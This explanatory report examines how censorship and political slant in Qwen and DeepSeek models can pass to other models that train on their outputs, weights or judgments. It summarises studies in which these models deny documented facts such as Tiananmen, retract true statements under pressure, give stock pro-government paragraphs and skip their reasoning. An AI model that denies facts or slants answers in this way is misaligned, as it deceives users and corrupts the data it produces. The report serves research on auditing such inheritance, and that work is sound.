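# Political and Ideological Conditioning Inherited from Foreign Open Models Used to Label and Generate Training Data

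## How open models write, label and judge other models' training data

Language model developers often use one model to write, label or grade training data for another. For much of this work they use Qwen, a model family from the Chinese technology company Alibaba, or the models of DeepSeek, an AI company in Hangzhou. Both companies publish open-weight models, whose trained parameters (the weights) anyone can download, run and modify. These models also show political conditioning, a trained tendency to refuse questions, deny or omit facts, or give praise on political subjects in line with the position of a government or the model's maker. In October 2026, CBS News reported on research in which Qwen did not acknowledge the violent suppression of the 2019 protests in Hong Kong (*Some topics are off limits inside popular Chinese-made free AI, researchers find*).

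A developer in Seattle or Rome who trains a new model on Qwen's answers wants Qwen's skill in mathematics but has no use for its account of Hong Kong. Whether the new model can learn the mathematics without also learning the account of Hong Kong is an empirical question, and the answer may well depend on when in training the foreign model's output is used.

### The stages of training

Pretraining comes first and uses by far the most text. The model reads a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Training then adjusts the parameters to make the token that actually follows more probable. The quantity that training reduces is

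L = −Σ log p(y_t | y_1, …, y_(t−1)),

the sum, over every position t in a document, of the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the true token. The result is a base model, which continues text fluently but does not dependably follow instructions. Nothing in the formula depends on who wrote the document. A page by a person and a page that Qwen has rewritten change the parameters by the same rule.

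*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes one pipeline in unusual detail, because the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), the Seattle non-profit behind the model, publishes its data and intermediate versions along with the finished weights. Ai2 pretrained Olmo 3 on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, then on 100 billion more in a phase called midtraining, which focuses on code, mathematics and question answering. It deliberately included instructions and reasoning in that phase, so model-written text can reach a base model well before chat training. The chip maker NVIDIA does something similar. In a test reported in *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), it added synthetic (model-written) questions and answers to 100 billion tokens of continued pretraining. The score on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, rose from 30.8 to 41.9, while the average mathematics score hardly changed, from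 87.6 to 87.9.

In instruction training, or supervised fine-tuning, the developer trains the base model on prompts paired with finished answers. The formula is the same, though developers normally apply it only to the answer. People can write these answers, but another model can write them faster and for less money. If the new model is meant to reason at length, the answer also includes a reasoning trace, the working that a reasoning model writes out before it replies.

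Preference training gives a model two answers to the same prompt, one chosen and one rejected, and trains it to make the chosen answer more likely relative to the other. In a common variant, the model writes its own answers, a second model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more likely. A program can check arithmetic or code without relying on a second model's preferences, but there is no such check for political questions.

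The teacher is the model that produces training data, and the student is the model that learns from it. Distillation means training a student on a teacher's outputs or on its output probabilities, which cover every possible next token rather than only the one the teacher wrote. An annotator model labels, scores or filters documents for a training set, and a judge model scores or ranks answers for training or evaluation. A single Qwen model can serve as teacher, annotator and judge in one project.

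Student models pick up habits that nobody meant to teach them. *Inherited, Not Invented* (2026) traces a harmless one, the "Wait" that reasoning models use to interrupt themselves. The paper's measure of the habit was below 0.01 in the base model Qwen2.5-32B and 3.25 in the version that DeepSeek fine-tuned on reasoning traces. Three other models started from the same base but went through reinforcement learning without a teacher's traces, and the measure stayed at or below 0.01 in all three. Since the base was the same, the traces are the obvious cause. However, a verbal tic that appears throughout the training text is about the easiest thing for a student to copy, whereas a political answer may occur in one example out of many thousands.

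In *Where Did This Sentence Come From?*, distilled models produced sentences derived from their teachers even in contexts that were new to them. The paper compares the probabilities that the teacher, the original student and the distilled student assign to each sentence the distilled student writes. This separates sentences that come from the teacher from those the student would have written anyway. The experiment tested reasoning, not politics, but it gives reason to doubt that a student will imitate its teacher only where the developer wants it to.

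### An invented page and an invented prompt

Suppose that a retired nurse puts a memoir of her years in Hong Kong on her website. Half of it is about trams and hospital canteens, and half is about the candlelight vigil that crowds held each June in Victoria Park for the people killed around Tiananmen Square in 1989. A crawler collects the page. The developer has more pages than it can use, so it uses a Qwen model as an annotator to rate each page from 0 to 5 for educational value, and keeps those that score 3 or more.

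The annotator might give the memoir a 2, because the prose is chatty or because it mentions the vigil. The page is then left out of the dataset, and nobody who reads the finished dataset can tell that it existed. If the score is 4, a rewriting model turns the memoir into a tidy encyclopaedic passage, which may keep the vigil, reduce it to "a yearly gathering", or omit it. The student model is pretrained on the rewritten passage.

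Some weeks later, the developer prepares instruction data by sending a teacher model the prompt "Why did crowds gather in Victoria Park every June?" The teacher writes a reasoning trace and an answer. The answer could be accurate, a refusal, or a paragraph about the park's lawns, and the student model trains on it unless someone filters it out. In preference training, the student writes two answers to the prompt, one that mentions 1989 and one that does not. A judge model scores the first 0.4 and the second 0.7, and training makes the student more likely to give the vaguer answer. The judge affects the student's training only through these scores.

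### Three routes of inheritance

A developer can inherit a foreign model's conditioning by building on its weights. A developer who fine-tunes Qwen starts with everything Qwen has learned, and it is unclear how much of that the later training removes. This applies to many commercial products built on Chinese weights.

A student model can also inherit conditioning through text, even if it wasn't built from a Chinese model's weights. In this case, it is trained on rewritten documents, reasoning traces and answers that a Chinese model produced. Anyone with access to the dataset can read this material and search it for refusals or stock phrases, although a mild slant is harder to find than a refusal.

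Bias inherited through selection leaves less evidence than bias inherited through generated text. An annotator or judge model affects which documents the student model is trained on and which of the student's answers training reinforces, but it adds no text of its own. The evidence of bias is in the discarded documents and losing answers, which the finished dataset does not contain. Developers have used Qwen models to label large web corpora for this kind of selection.

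The routes often overlap, which makes their effects hard to separate. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, the model with the "Wait" habit, has Qwen's weights and was trained on a Chinese teacher's traces. If it declines to discuss Tiananmen, the refusal could come from either. To isolate the effect of text or selection, a researcher needs a student whose weights come from elsewhere, or at least a careful comparison of the same student before and after training.

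### Developers that name their teachers

NVIDIA is the clearest case among large Western developers. According to *NVIDIA Nemotron Nano 2* (2025), DeepSeek-R1-0528, a version of DeepSeek's reasoning model, wrote the responses to the mathematics, science and coding prompts. Qwen3-235B-A22B wrote the conversational responses, to prompts from the LMSYS dataset, a collection of real people's chats with language models. The same Qwen model also simulated tool use by writing the parts of the user, the assistant and the server that the assistant calls. The conversational portion matters most for political inheritance because people ask chatbots about history and governments, subjects that rarely come up in a geometry problem.

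NVIDIA has also used a judge derived from Qwen. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) lists Qwen3-Nemotron-235B-A22B-GenRM as the reward model for its reinforcement learning from human feedback, and the name indicates that NVIDIA built it from Qwen3. Qwen's weights are in the judge, not in the model being trained.

To train Ai2's Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues built preference pairs from the thinking traces of Qwen3 32B, following a method from *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) by Geng and colleagues. *Decomposing the Delta* (2026) outlines the more usual method, in which strong teacher models write answers that are then ranked. Geng and colleagues skip the ranking. In their best dataset, the chosen answer always comes from a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters and the rejected one from a Qwen model with 1.5 billion. The larger model is right more often and gives more detail, and the model being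 trained learns from the difference. Each of their datasets holds 264,806 pairs.

The method's effect on political behaviour is unclear. If both Qwen models give the same stock answer about Taiwan, the two responses barely differ on that point, and the model being trained should learn little from the pair. If the larger Qwen model is more thoroughly conditioned than the smaller one, the method would reward that conditioning along with the detail in its answers.

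Developers can train on a good deal of text from Qwen and DeepSeek without ever running a Chinese model, because datasets published by other companies contain it. *EngGPT2* (2026) describes an Italian model that its makers call "sovereign", a term that usually implies independence from foreign suppliers. Its training data include NVIDIA's Nemotron-Pretraining-SFT-v1, for which Qwen3 and DeepSeek models generated multiple-choice questions with worked solutions, along with material on code, mathematics, general knowledge and reading comprehension. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) lists the same dataset, and the mathematics part alone, repeated five times, makes up 4.1 percent of that model's training mix. This does not show that either model has acquired any political behaviour, and mathematics is unlikely to transmit it.

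### The scale of use

The available adoption figures mostly measure how often developers build on a model's weights. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked about 1,500 open models on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing them. It counted 942.1 million cumulative downloads of Qwen by March 2026, against 476 million for Meta's Llama. Of the new derivatives (fine-tuned or otherwise adapted models) in February 2026, 70 percent had a Chinese base, up from 10 percent in November 2023, and Qwen alone accounted for 69 percent. February may have been a high month, since the report puts Qwen's steady level from May 2025 at "40% or more". An earlier Stanford analysis, summarised in The Decoder's *China captured the global lead in open-weight AI development during 2025*, gives 63 percent for Chinese bases in September 2025.

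The number of Qwen derivatives depends on which models are counted. Hugging Face (2026) found more than 113,000 in March, or over 200,000 counting every model with a Qwen tag. By August its figure was 151,448, growing by some 180 to 210 a day, according to a passage that Constellation Research quotes. Alibaba claims more than 300,000. On downloads, *Alibaba's Qwen becomes world's most downloaded open AI model* (2026), from China's trade-promotion council, CCPIT, reports about 2.045 billion from Hugging Face in 2026, against 418 million for Google's models. It explains Alibaba's larger figure of 3 billion as a cumulative total across all platforms. *Alibaba's AI models reach 3 billion downloads, outpacing Meta and Google*, a Bloomberg story in The Straits Times, attributes the 3 billion to the past six months. The cumulative reading is safer because it explains the gap between Alibaba's figure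 and the Hugging Face count.

These numbers are a poor measure of how much a model is used as a teacher, annotator or judge. Lambert and Brand count any request for a model's files as a download, so automated software tests inflate the totals, while a company that downloads Qwen once and uses it to write billions of tokens of training data may count once. They identify derivatives by a tag that names the base model, and a model trained on Qwen's text but not built from Qwen has no reason to carry that tag. Their regional tally therefore counts Nemotron and Olmo as American. The tally also shows that Qwen is strongest among models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, while DeepSeek accounts for 47 percent of downloads of models above 250 billion, the size class of DeepSeek-R1. DeepSeek could therefore play a larger part in writing training data than its modest overall download count suggests.

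### Why developers choose them

Developers use Chinese open models partly because of cost. The weights are free, so a developer who wants millions of answers pays only for computing time, and the Bloomberg story describes the models as relatively cheap and easy to adapt. Licensing is another reason. According to The Decoder's summary, the Stanford researchers note that the current flagship models come under the Apache 2.0 or MIT licence, which place almost no limits on use or redistribution. By contrast, OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms of use restrict training competing models on their outputs. Data from Chinese models can still carry conditions. *EngGPT2* records that anyone who distributes a model trained on the NVIDIA dataset becomes subject to requirements from the Qwen and DeepSeek licence agreements.

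Quality is another reason to use a Chinese teacher. Ettinger and colleagues report that Qwen3 32B scores 95.4 on MATH, a set of competition problems, compared with 49.2 for Ai2's previous model of that size and 87.4 for Google's Gemma 3 27B. A developer in Ai2's position had much to gain from such a teacher. Lambert and Brand found that the best Chinese open models were still ahead of the best American ones in January 2026, although their lead in quality was smaller than their lead in downloads. Developers who would rather avoid a Chinese teacher have alternatives, such as OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-120B, which *Where Did This Sentence Come From?* tested as a teacher alongside DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen's QwQ-32B.

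## What Qwen and DeepSeek refuse, deny and praise

Alibaba and DeepSeek are subject to Chinese rules on what generative AI may produce, chiefly the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, in force since 15 August 2023. Article 4 requires generative AI to uphold "core socialist values". It also prohibits inciting the overthrow of the socialist system, inciting separatism and "harming the nation's image" (translated in Pan and Xu, 2026, *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*). The last category is so broad that it could cover an accurate paragraph about mass detention in Xinjiang, and a company can comply by training its model to refuse the subject or describe it favourably.

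Article 17 requires providers of services "with public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization" to pass a security assessment and file their algorithms with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, before launch. By November 2025, 611 services and 306 apps had registered, according to CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the Spillover Effects of Political Alignment*. The regulator also intervenes after launch. Pan and Xu quote its report on a campaign from April to July 2025, in which companies such as 360 made their models more accurate at blocking politically sensitive content.

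A technical standard, TC260-003 of February 2024, turns these duties into tests. The provider compiles a bank of questions the model should refuse, and the model must refuse at least 95 percent of them. A second bank holds questions the model should answer, including some about China's political system and history, and the model may refuse no more than 5 percent of these. A model that refused everything about China would therefore fail, so companies have a reason to train their models to give acceptable answers as well as to refuse.

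It is less clear whether the rules cover weights published on Hugging Face. Article 2 exempts research and applications that do not serve the public in mainland China, and *Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models* (2026), an article from the anoni.net community, found no provision specifically on publishing weights. Pan and Xu write that the Measures require government approval of all Chinese language models before release, which seems too strong given Articles 2 and 17. Whether the rules cover weights may matter little in practice, because Alibaba and DeepSeek also serve the Chinese public, and training a second, uncensored model for foreigners would cost them money. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, describes the rules as unusually well developed for services hosted in China and adds that the released weights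 already contain some political discipline.

### Pan and Xu's 145 questions

Pan and Xu wrote their questions in Chinese in June 2023 and translated them into English. Nearly all begin with "Please tell me about" and then name a person, event, law or institution. The subjects come from events that Chinese censors had suppressed on social media, Human Rights Watch reports, and Chinese-language Wikipedia pages that the government had individually blocked. The subjects include the man who faced the tanks in 1989 and a protest over lead poisoning in Jiangsu. Pan and Xu classed 30 questions as less sensitive after checking that the censored search engine Baidu returned information on their subjects, which include Deng Xiaoping, the Charity Law and the novel *Nineteen Eighty-Four*.

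They put the questions to four Chinese models (BaiChuan, ChatGLM and Ernie Bot in 2023, DeepSeek in 2025) and five American ones (two versions of Llama 2 and three of OpenAI's GPT models). Qwen was not among them. They asked each model every question in 100 separate conversations, in random order. When asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60 percent of the time, DeepSeek about 36 percent, Ernie Bot 32 percent and ChatGLM 10 percent. The American models refused between 0 and 2.8 percent of the time. CEIAS gives the Chinese range as 30 to 60 percent, which leaves out ChatGLM. The ChatGLM version in the study predates the Measures, so its low rate fits the view that regulation drives refusals, although Pan and Xu note that the model's academic origins could also explain it.

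The other two measures separate the groups less cleanly. Chinese models gave shorter answers on average, even with refusals excluded. But the supporting information for Pan and Xu's *Political Censorship in Large Language Models Originating from China* shows that DeepSeek's answers, excluding refusals, ran to roughly 390 to 425 characters, against 380 to 390 for GPT-4. Much of the gap between the groups comes from GPT-4o, which wrote nearly 1,000.

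Inaccuracy rates also differ between the Chinese models. An answer counts as completely inaccurate if it leaves out the key components of the correct one. For example, an answer about Gao Yu must state that she is a journalist and that the authorities arrested her. DeepSeek failed this test about 22 percent of the time. BaiChuan and ChatGLM failed about 8 percent of the time, within the range of 6 to 10 percent for the American models. BaiChuan's low rate is not evidence of candour, because it refuses most questions and so has fewer chances to be wrong.

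Pan and Xu sort the inaccurate answers into three patterns. Some dispute the premise, as when a Chinese model answered that no official information in China identified Wei Jingsheng as a democracy activist. Others omit the main point, as when an account of internet censorship left out the Great Firewall. The rest are fabrications, as when a model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize laureate, as a Japanese scientist who worked on nuclear weapons technology. This last example could be censorship or ignorance, since language models invent biographies for obscure people whatever their politics.

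The gap in refusals might come from Chinese training text, which decades of censorship have thinned out, rather than from deliberate training. The paper tested this by asking the same questions in English, where refusals should largely disappear if the text alone were responsible. Refusals fell for all models, but by much less than the difference between Chinese and American models. The gap also shrank on the 30 less sensitive questions, which it should not do if Chinese models were merely weaker or more cautious in general. This is good evidence for targeted restriction, but the paper acknowledges that it does not prove regulation was the cause, because the study compared existing models at particular moments and could not observe what the companies did.

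BaiChuan refuses questions about democratic movements most often, followed by ethnic issues and protests, and refuses few about Chinese leaders, policies and historical events. The other Chinese models show a similar order. Some refusals are harder to predict. DeepSeek declined to give travel advice about the Mutianyu section of the Great Wall, possibly because rock inscriptions nearby praise Mao Zedong. A developer who removes political prompts before sending a batch to a Chinese teacher model would probably not remove that one.

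### Baselines for current Qwen models

The most recent numbers for Qwen come from two companies that publish modified versions of it, which look more useful when the original's measured censorship rate is high. In October 2026, Interpretic AI put Pan and Xu's questions to Qwen3.8-27B in Chinese. A second language model judged 98 of the 113 answers to sensitive questions (86.7 percent) to be censored. *Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models* points out that Interpretic does not name the judging model or report any check by hand. Without its 30 less sensitive questions, Pan and Xu's list has 115, two more than the 113 Interpretic reports.

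This 86.7 percent and DeepSeek's 36 percent measure different things, so they don't show that Qwen is more than twice as censored. Pan and Xu used keywords to count refusals across all 145 questions. Interpretic's judge checked only the answers to sensitive questions, and looked for censorship, which can occur without a refusal.

Hirundo, the other company, wrote its own 500-question benchmark, CCPC-500, and reported that 46.6 percent of answers from Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B-Instruct, a model for programmers, contained censorship, bias or propaganda. *Qwen Political Bias Persists in Uncensored Models* (Mills, 2026), from the same month, reports censorship or bias in nearly nine in ten of a Qwen model's answers on sensitive geopolitical topics. No single figure describes "Qwen", because either the models or the questions differ a great deal. By 1 November, nobody outside the two companies appeared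 to have replicated their measurements, and the Qwen team had not responded.

Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026), in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, looked more closely at false answers. One of the two main models they studied was Qwen3-32B, whose reasoning traces Ai2 used in preference training for Olmo 3. They generated 80 questions on each of 12 sensitive topics, had the model answer each question five times, and kept the 100 questions it answered least accurately, 90 of them for the final test. On these questions, the model often stated falsehoods about Falun Gong, the Uyghurs or the Tiananmen protests, but occasionally answered correctly.

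The occasional correct answers show that the model has learned the facts and that training suppresses them, which the answer about Liu Xiaobo could not show. A developer who samples several answers to one prompt may therefore collect both a true account and a denial from the same model. Turning on reasoning mode did not significantly change honesty. The experiment cannot be used to estimate how often Qwen3 denies facts in general, because the researchers chose questions that drew bad answers.

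A denial can also appear midway through a conversation. Jonathan Hall, who reviews Britain's state threats legislation, described one in the Daily Telegraph, which Rediff's *'Nothing Happened At Tiananmen Square In June 1989'* quotes. Qwen 3 had referred to a military deployment, but when Hall pressed it, it responded "I now retract" and denied that any deployment had taken place on 4 June 1989. Its output also included the explanation that the Cyberspace Administration strictly regulates discussion of Tiananmen. This explanation is weak evidence, since a model can generate a plausible account of its own rules without access to how its makers trained it.

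Praise is harder to count than refusal. China Media Project's *Tokens of AI Bias* (2026) argues that Alibaba has trained Qwen3 to give positive information on anything related to China, and contrasts this with the "half-baked censorship" that developers saw in Chinese models a year earlier. If that is right, searching a dataset for refusals would miss much of the slant Qwen3 adds. To establish this, researchers would need to audit ordinary answers for slant and ask comparable questions about other countries.

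### The US government's tests of DeepSeek and Kimi

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards agency NIST, has run its own political tests on Chinese models. NIST's announcement of the DeepSeek evaluation quotes the Commerce Secretary declaring that "American AI dominates". The political results are more modest than this partisan framing.

TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reports that DeepSeek V3.1's answers matched misleading Chinese Communist Party talking points 5 percent of the time in English and 12 percent in Chinese. CAISI found four times as many inaccurate and misleading answers from DeepSeek's models as from American ones, according to Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025). Still, at least 88 percent of V3.1's answers in each language did not match the talking points.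 iHLS reports that the question set had 190 questions and that DeepSeek's outputs "consistently reflected" Party narratives in both languages, which is hard to reconcile with rates of 5 and 12 percent.

CAISI later tested Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. NIST reports that Kimi's answers in Chinese agreed with about 26 percent of the Party's talking points, roughly as many as those of DeepSeek-R1-0528, which generated mathematics, science and coding answers for NVIDIA. Kimi's figure was 7 percent in English and minimal in Spanish and Arabic. These scores measure agreement with particular claims, and a refusal repeats none, so a model could presumably score low and still refuse a large share of Pan and Xu's questions.

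### Weights and service filters

Software around a hosted chatbot can block a question before the model receives it. Otherwise, the model generates an answer shaped by its training, and the software can replace or delete that answer before the user sees it. Someone who downloads the weights gets the trained model without this software.

Tests of a hosted service mix the behavior of the model's weights with censorship added by the service. Pan and Xu queried the models they tested through programming interfaces (APIs), and in manual trials they also found censorship applied to whole conversations and accounts, including threads that the service shut down and deleted. Their figures for DeepSeek therefore may not reflect how its weights behave on their own.

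SpeechMap, a public project that records which requests models refuse, tested Qwen3's open-weight models in May 2025. According to the summary of the results in *Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models*, these models broadly censored criticism of China. SpeechMap also recorded many API errors from Qwen-Max, a separate commercial model, and interprets them as an extra layer of censorship in the service. The errors could have other causes, but that would not affect the open-weight result. Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) found in *R1dacted* that DeepSeek's R1 still censored its answers when they ran the model themselves. It usually gave a stock positive statement about China, with no reasoning trace, and only occasionally refused explicitly.

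This division is less clear for training data than for downloads. A developer who runs Qwen locally collects whatever the model produces. If a developer buys answers from Alibaba's API, the filter could also affect the dataset, perhaps by adding stock replies but probably more often by causing requests to fail and drop out. A student model trained on that dataset could then lack examples on a topic that Qwen itself would have answered.

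### The language and wording of the question

Pan and Xu, CAISI and SpeechMap all found more political conditioning in Chinese than in English. In SpeechMap's tests, Qwen3's censorship appeared in Finnish only in some cases. But generating data in a European language may not protect a developer from this conditioning. *Controlling information in the age of AI* describes more than 100 prompts to three Chinese chatbots, where questions in English, French and Japanese brought almost the same refusals and official phrasing as questions in Mandarin. Those tests used chatbots rather than downloaded weights, and a filter that works by topic could explain the similarity between languages, though the tests do not establish this.

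In older experiments by Leonard Lin, summarised by Willison (2024), Qwen 2 refused the same questions over 80 percent less often in Chinese than in English, the reverse of the usual pattern. But some of the Chinese answers were lectures or nationalist propaganda. The answers also depended on phrasing. "What is the political status of Taiwan?" produced the statement that Taiwan had never been a country, while "Tell me about Taiwan" produced a description of a self-governed entity since 1949. A benchmark that uses one phrasing per topic can miss such differences, and Pan and Xu acknowledge that they did not study the effect of wording.

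American models' answers also vary with the language of the question. *State media control influences large language models* (Nature, 2026) reports two audits in which commercial models answered more positively about China's institutions and leaders in Chinese than in English. GPT-4o and Claude Opus are among the models with this pattern, according to *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’ finds that AI models can’t hallucinate* (Osmonbekov, 2026). A likely source is the models' training text. *An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLMs* (Ahmed, Knockel and Greenstadt, 2025) uses "censorship bias" for the effect of training on text that a state has censored, with no refusal training involved. So if a student model gives a Beijing-friendly answer in Chinese, a Chinese teacher model is only one possible source.

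### Refusals that every model gives

A refusal on a Chinese subject is not always political either. Qwen will probably refuse to give instructions for building a bomb to use in Tiananmen Square, and so will models from OpenAI, Google and Meta. Naseh and colleagues call this global censorship, meaning that the model under test and a set of reference models all refuse. They call it local censorship when only the model under test refuses a question, or answers it inaccurately in line with its owner's policies.

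Before building their own test, Naseh and colleagues examined an existing set of 1,156 prompts on topics sensitive to the Chinese Communist Party. R1 censored a substantial portion of them, but OpenAI's o3-mini-high also refused around 83 percent. Many of the prompts were harmful requests with a Chinese setting, so R1's refusal rate on this set alone doesn't show political censorship. Only the remaining 17 percent, or about 200 prompts, could show R1 refusing what o3-mini-high would answer.

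Naseh and colleagues built their own dataset by removing every prompt that o3-mini-high, GPT-4o or Llama-3-8B-Instruct flagged as unsafe or harmful, then keeping those that R1 censored, about 10,030 in English. The filter probably excludes some prompts that R1 censors for political reasons, because one over-cautious reference model is enough to remove a prompt. R1's censorship rate on the final set is 100 percent by construction, so the set is useful mainly for testing other models.

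The definition also depends on which models serve as the reference. If future reference models learn refusals from Qwen or DeepSeek by training on their answers, this kind of comparison would begin to classify Chinese political censorship as global. Reference models trained without the output of Chinese models would avoid the problem, but few developers publish enough about their training data for anyone to check.

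## DeepSeek-R1 and the models trained on its reasoning traces

DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 in January 2025, along with six smaller models trained on reasoning traces and answers from R1's development. Four of these distilled models started from Qwen's weights and two from Meta's Llama. R1 censors heavily, and anyone can download the distilled models and ask them the same questions. Naseh and colleagues did so in May 2025, in what appears to be the first study designed to test whether a Chinese model's censorship passes to models trained on its output. DeepSeek has since replaced R1 with newer models such as V3.1, so the results are a poor guide to what its current models pass on. But R1's traces remain in training datasets, including NVIDIA's.

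### R1's empty reasoning traces

To find sensitive topics, Naseh and colleagues collected 1,965 articles from China Digital Times, an outlet that republishes material deleted from the Chinese internet. They used these articles and the site's other content to draw up 96 categories. GPT-4o then wrote 1,164 questions. Many more came from two collections of about 85 million posts each, one from Twitter and one from Reddit, which the researchers filtered for clear English questions about China. They then removed unsafe questions and those that R1 answered, which left the 10,030 prompts. About nine in ten of these came from people's online posts.

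On these prompts, R1 opens its reasoning trace and immediately closes it. It then gives a stock paragraph in line with Beijing's position in 97.3 percent of cases and an explicit refusal in 2.7 percent. For example, when asked about the historical context of Taiwan's independence movement, it produced no reasoning and stated that Taiwan had been part of China since ancient times.

To estimate how often R1 censors, the researchers had GPT-4.1 write 30 new questions in each of 96 categories, then asked R1 all 2,880. R1 censored every question in 66 categories and more than 90 percent of questions in 86. The lowest rate was 20 out of 30, for questions about the Great Leap Forward. R1 therefore censors most direct English questions on these subjects, although it summarised and translated articles about them without any sign of censorship.

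R1's censorship also varied by language. When the researchers translated the 10,030 prompts, R1 censored 99.6 percent in Chinese, 81.3 percent in Korean and 61.2 percent in Farsi. A developer who used R1 to write training data in Farsi would therefore collect more uncensored answers on these subjects than one who used it in English or Chinese.

### The six distilled models

Naseh and colleagues gave the same 10,030 English prompts to each distilled model and to DeepSeek-V3, the general-purpose model that supplied some of R1's training data. They counted stock answers and refusals, separating those with an empty reasoning trace from those where the model wrote some reasoning first.

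| Model | Censored with no reasoning | Censored after some reasoning | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 0.01% | 0.25% | 0.26% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.03% | 0.26% | 0.29% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 0.01% | 0.28% | 0.29% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 0.07% | 0.23% | 0.30% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.00% | 0.25% | 0.25% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 0.00% | 0.15% | 0.15% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 13.40% | – | 13.40% |

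The highest rate among the distilled models amounts to about 30 prompts. Most of the exceptions concerned the Tiananmen Square massacre. In one, the distilled model introduced itself as DeepSeek-R1 in its reasoning trace and then refused to answer. Naseh and colleagues think it plausible that a few censored examples entered the distilled models' training data.

Taken alone, the table suggests that a student can learn R1's reasoning while picking up almost none of its censorship. The test's definition of censorship may partly explain this result. GPT-4.1 classified the answers in the paper's other experiments, and presumably in this one. It was instructed to label an answer as censored if it refused or offered slogans in place of a substantive response, and to count partial answers and factual errors as uncensored. An account of the 1989 protests that mentioned "unrest" but left out the deaths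 could therefore be labeled uncensored.

This limitation seems important for QwQ-32B, Alibaba's reasoning model, which clearly refused only 13 of the 10,030 prompts. The model may be less censored than R1, or it may have given slanted answers instead of refusing, which would not show up in a count of clear refusals.

### The 800,000 training samples

The subject matter of the training data could also explain the low rates. DeepSeek used about 800,000 samples for the distillation. *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (Rager, Wendler and colleagues, 2025) describes R1's fine-tuning tasks as largely logic, reasoning and coding. R1's work on a geometry problem contains nothing about Taiwan for a student model to copy, although research on subliminal learning suggests that traits can sometimes pass through unrelated text.

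Which version of R1 generated the samples also matters. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang et al., 2025) describes several intermediate versions, or checkpoints. DeepSeek trained V3-Base, the base model of DeepSeek-V3, on a few thousand examples of conversational reasoning to make a checkpoint called Dev1. It then trained Dev1 with reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks, using rewards that a program could compute, to make Dev2. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), the model from this stage then generated candidate answers, and DeepSeek kept the best (rejection sampling). DeepSeek mixed these with non-reasoning data to make a set of roughly 800,000 samples, almost certainly the set it used for the distilled models.

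Fine-tuning on that set produced Dev3, and a second round of reinforcement learning turned Dev3 into the released R1. In that round, one reward model scored answers for helpfulness and another scored responses for safety. DeepSeek had trained the safety model on responses to 106,000 prompts, labelled safe or unsafe under guidelines that the paper does not describe in detail. The safety model scored the whole response, including the reasoning trace. If the guidelines covered politics, a trace that discussed Tiananmen could have lowered R1's score even when the final answer was a refusal, and an empty trace would have avoided the penalty.

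R1's pattern may therefore have appeared, or become much stronger, only in the final round. In that case the students learned from samples written before R1 acquired most of its censorship, and their low rates are weak evidence about traces from the finished model. This can only be part of the explanation. Guo and colleagues took non-reasoning data from the set used to fine-tune DeepSeek-V3, and DeepSeek-V3 censored 13.4 percent of the prompts, so that data probably contained some stock answers from the start.

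### A much higher rate in the same models

These explanations assume that the students censor very little. Cyberey and Evans (2025), in *Steering the CensorShip*, tested three of the same models a month earlier and found the opposite. They used two sets of prompts, 1,455 in total, on topics the Chinese Communist Party would probably object to, along with 513 harmful requests and 500 harmless ones. On the sensitive prompts, the Qwen-based students with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters refused 25, 32 and 44 percent of the time, respectively, and skipped their reasoning 60, 75 and 75 percent of the time.

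Nearly all the refusals followed an empty trace, as R1's do. The students answered a further 35, 44 and 33 percent of the sensitive prompts without reasoning, and many of these answers were official statements. When asked about the geopolitical consequences of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, the 32-billion-parameter model wrote about peaceful reunification and did not mention any consequences. It also responded to a harmful request about turning public opinion against someone, which did not mention China, with a paragraph on the Communist Party's devotion to the people.

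Cyberey and Evans counted refusals by searching for set phrases, which can flag answers that are not refusals. But the same search flagged only about 2 percent of answers to harmless prompts, and the models skipped their reasoning on no more than 3 percent of those prompts. These rates are too low for false positives to explain a refusal rate of 44 percent.

Prompt choice could explain some of the difference from Naseh and colleagues' result. The larger of the two sensitive sets seems to be a version of the older one in which many prompts are harmful requests that other models also refuse. But if the students refused these prompts mainly because they were harmful, they should have refused openly harmful requests at least as often. They refused only 7, 23 and 26 percent of those, and skipped their reasoning on at most 5 percent.

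A more likely cause is a line break. DeepSeek advises users to start the model's response with the marker that opens the reasoning trace, followed by a line break, because the models sometimes skip their reasoning otherwise. Cyberey and Evans supplied the marker without the line break. The model then usually reasoned as normal if its next token was a single line break, and left the trace empty if it was a double one. If Naseh and colleagues followed DeepSeek's advice, they made it much harder for the students to produce the empty trace that comes before most of R1's stock answers.

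They report using DeepSeek's recommended temperature, which controls how random the output is, but don't say how they formatted the start of the response. Their table fits this explanation, because most of the few censored responses came after some reasoning. They ran the students on one to four graphics processors, which could not have held the full 671-billion-parameter R1. R1 therefore probably ran on a different system, perhaps with different formatting, and that could explain some of the apparent gap between R1 and its students.

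No published experiment seems to have tested these models on the same prompts with and without the line break, though it would be easy to do. If formatting is the cause, the distilled models did inherit R1's censorship, and whether a user sees it depends on how the surrounding software formats the prompt. A developer could test a distilled model in one format, find almost no censorship, and then sell a product that uses the other format.

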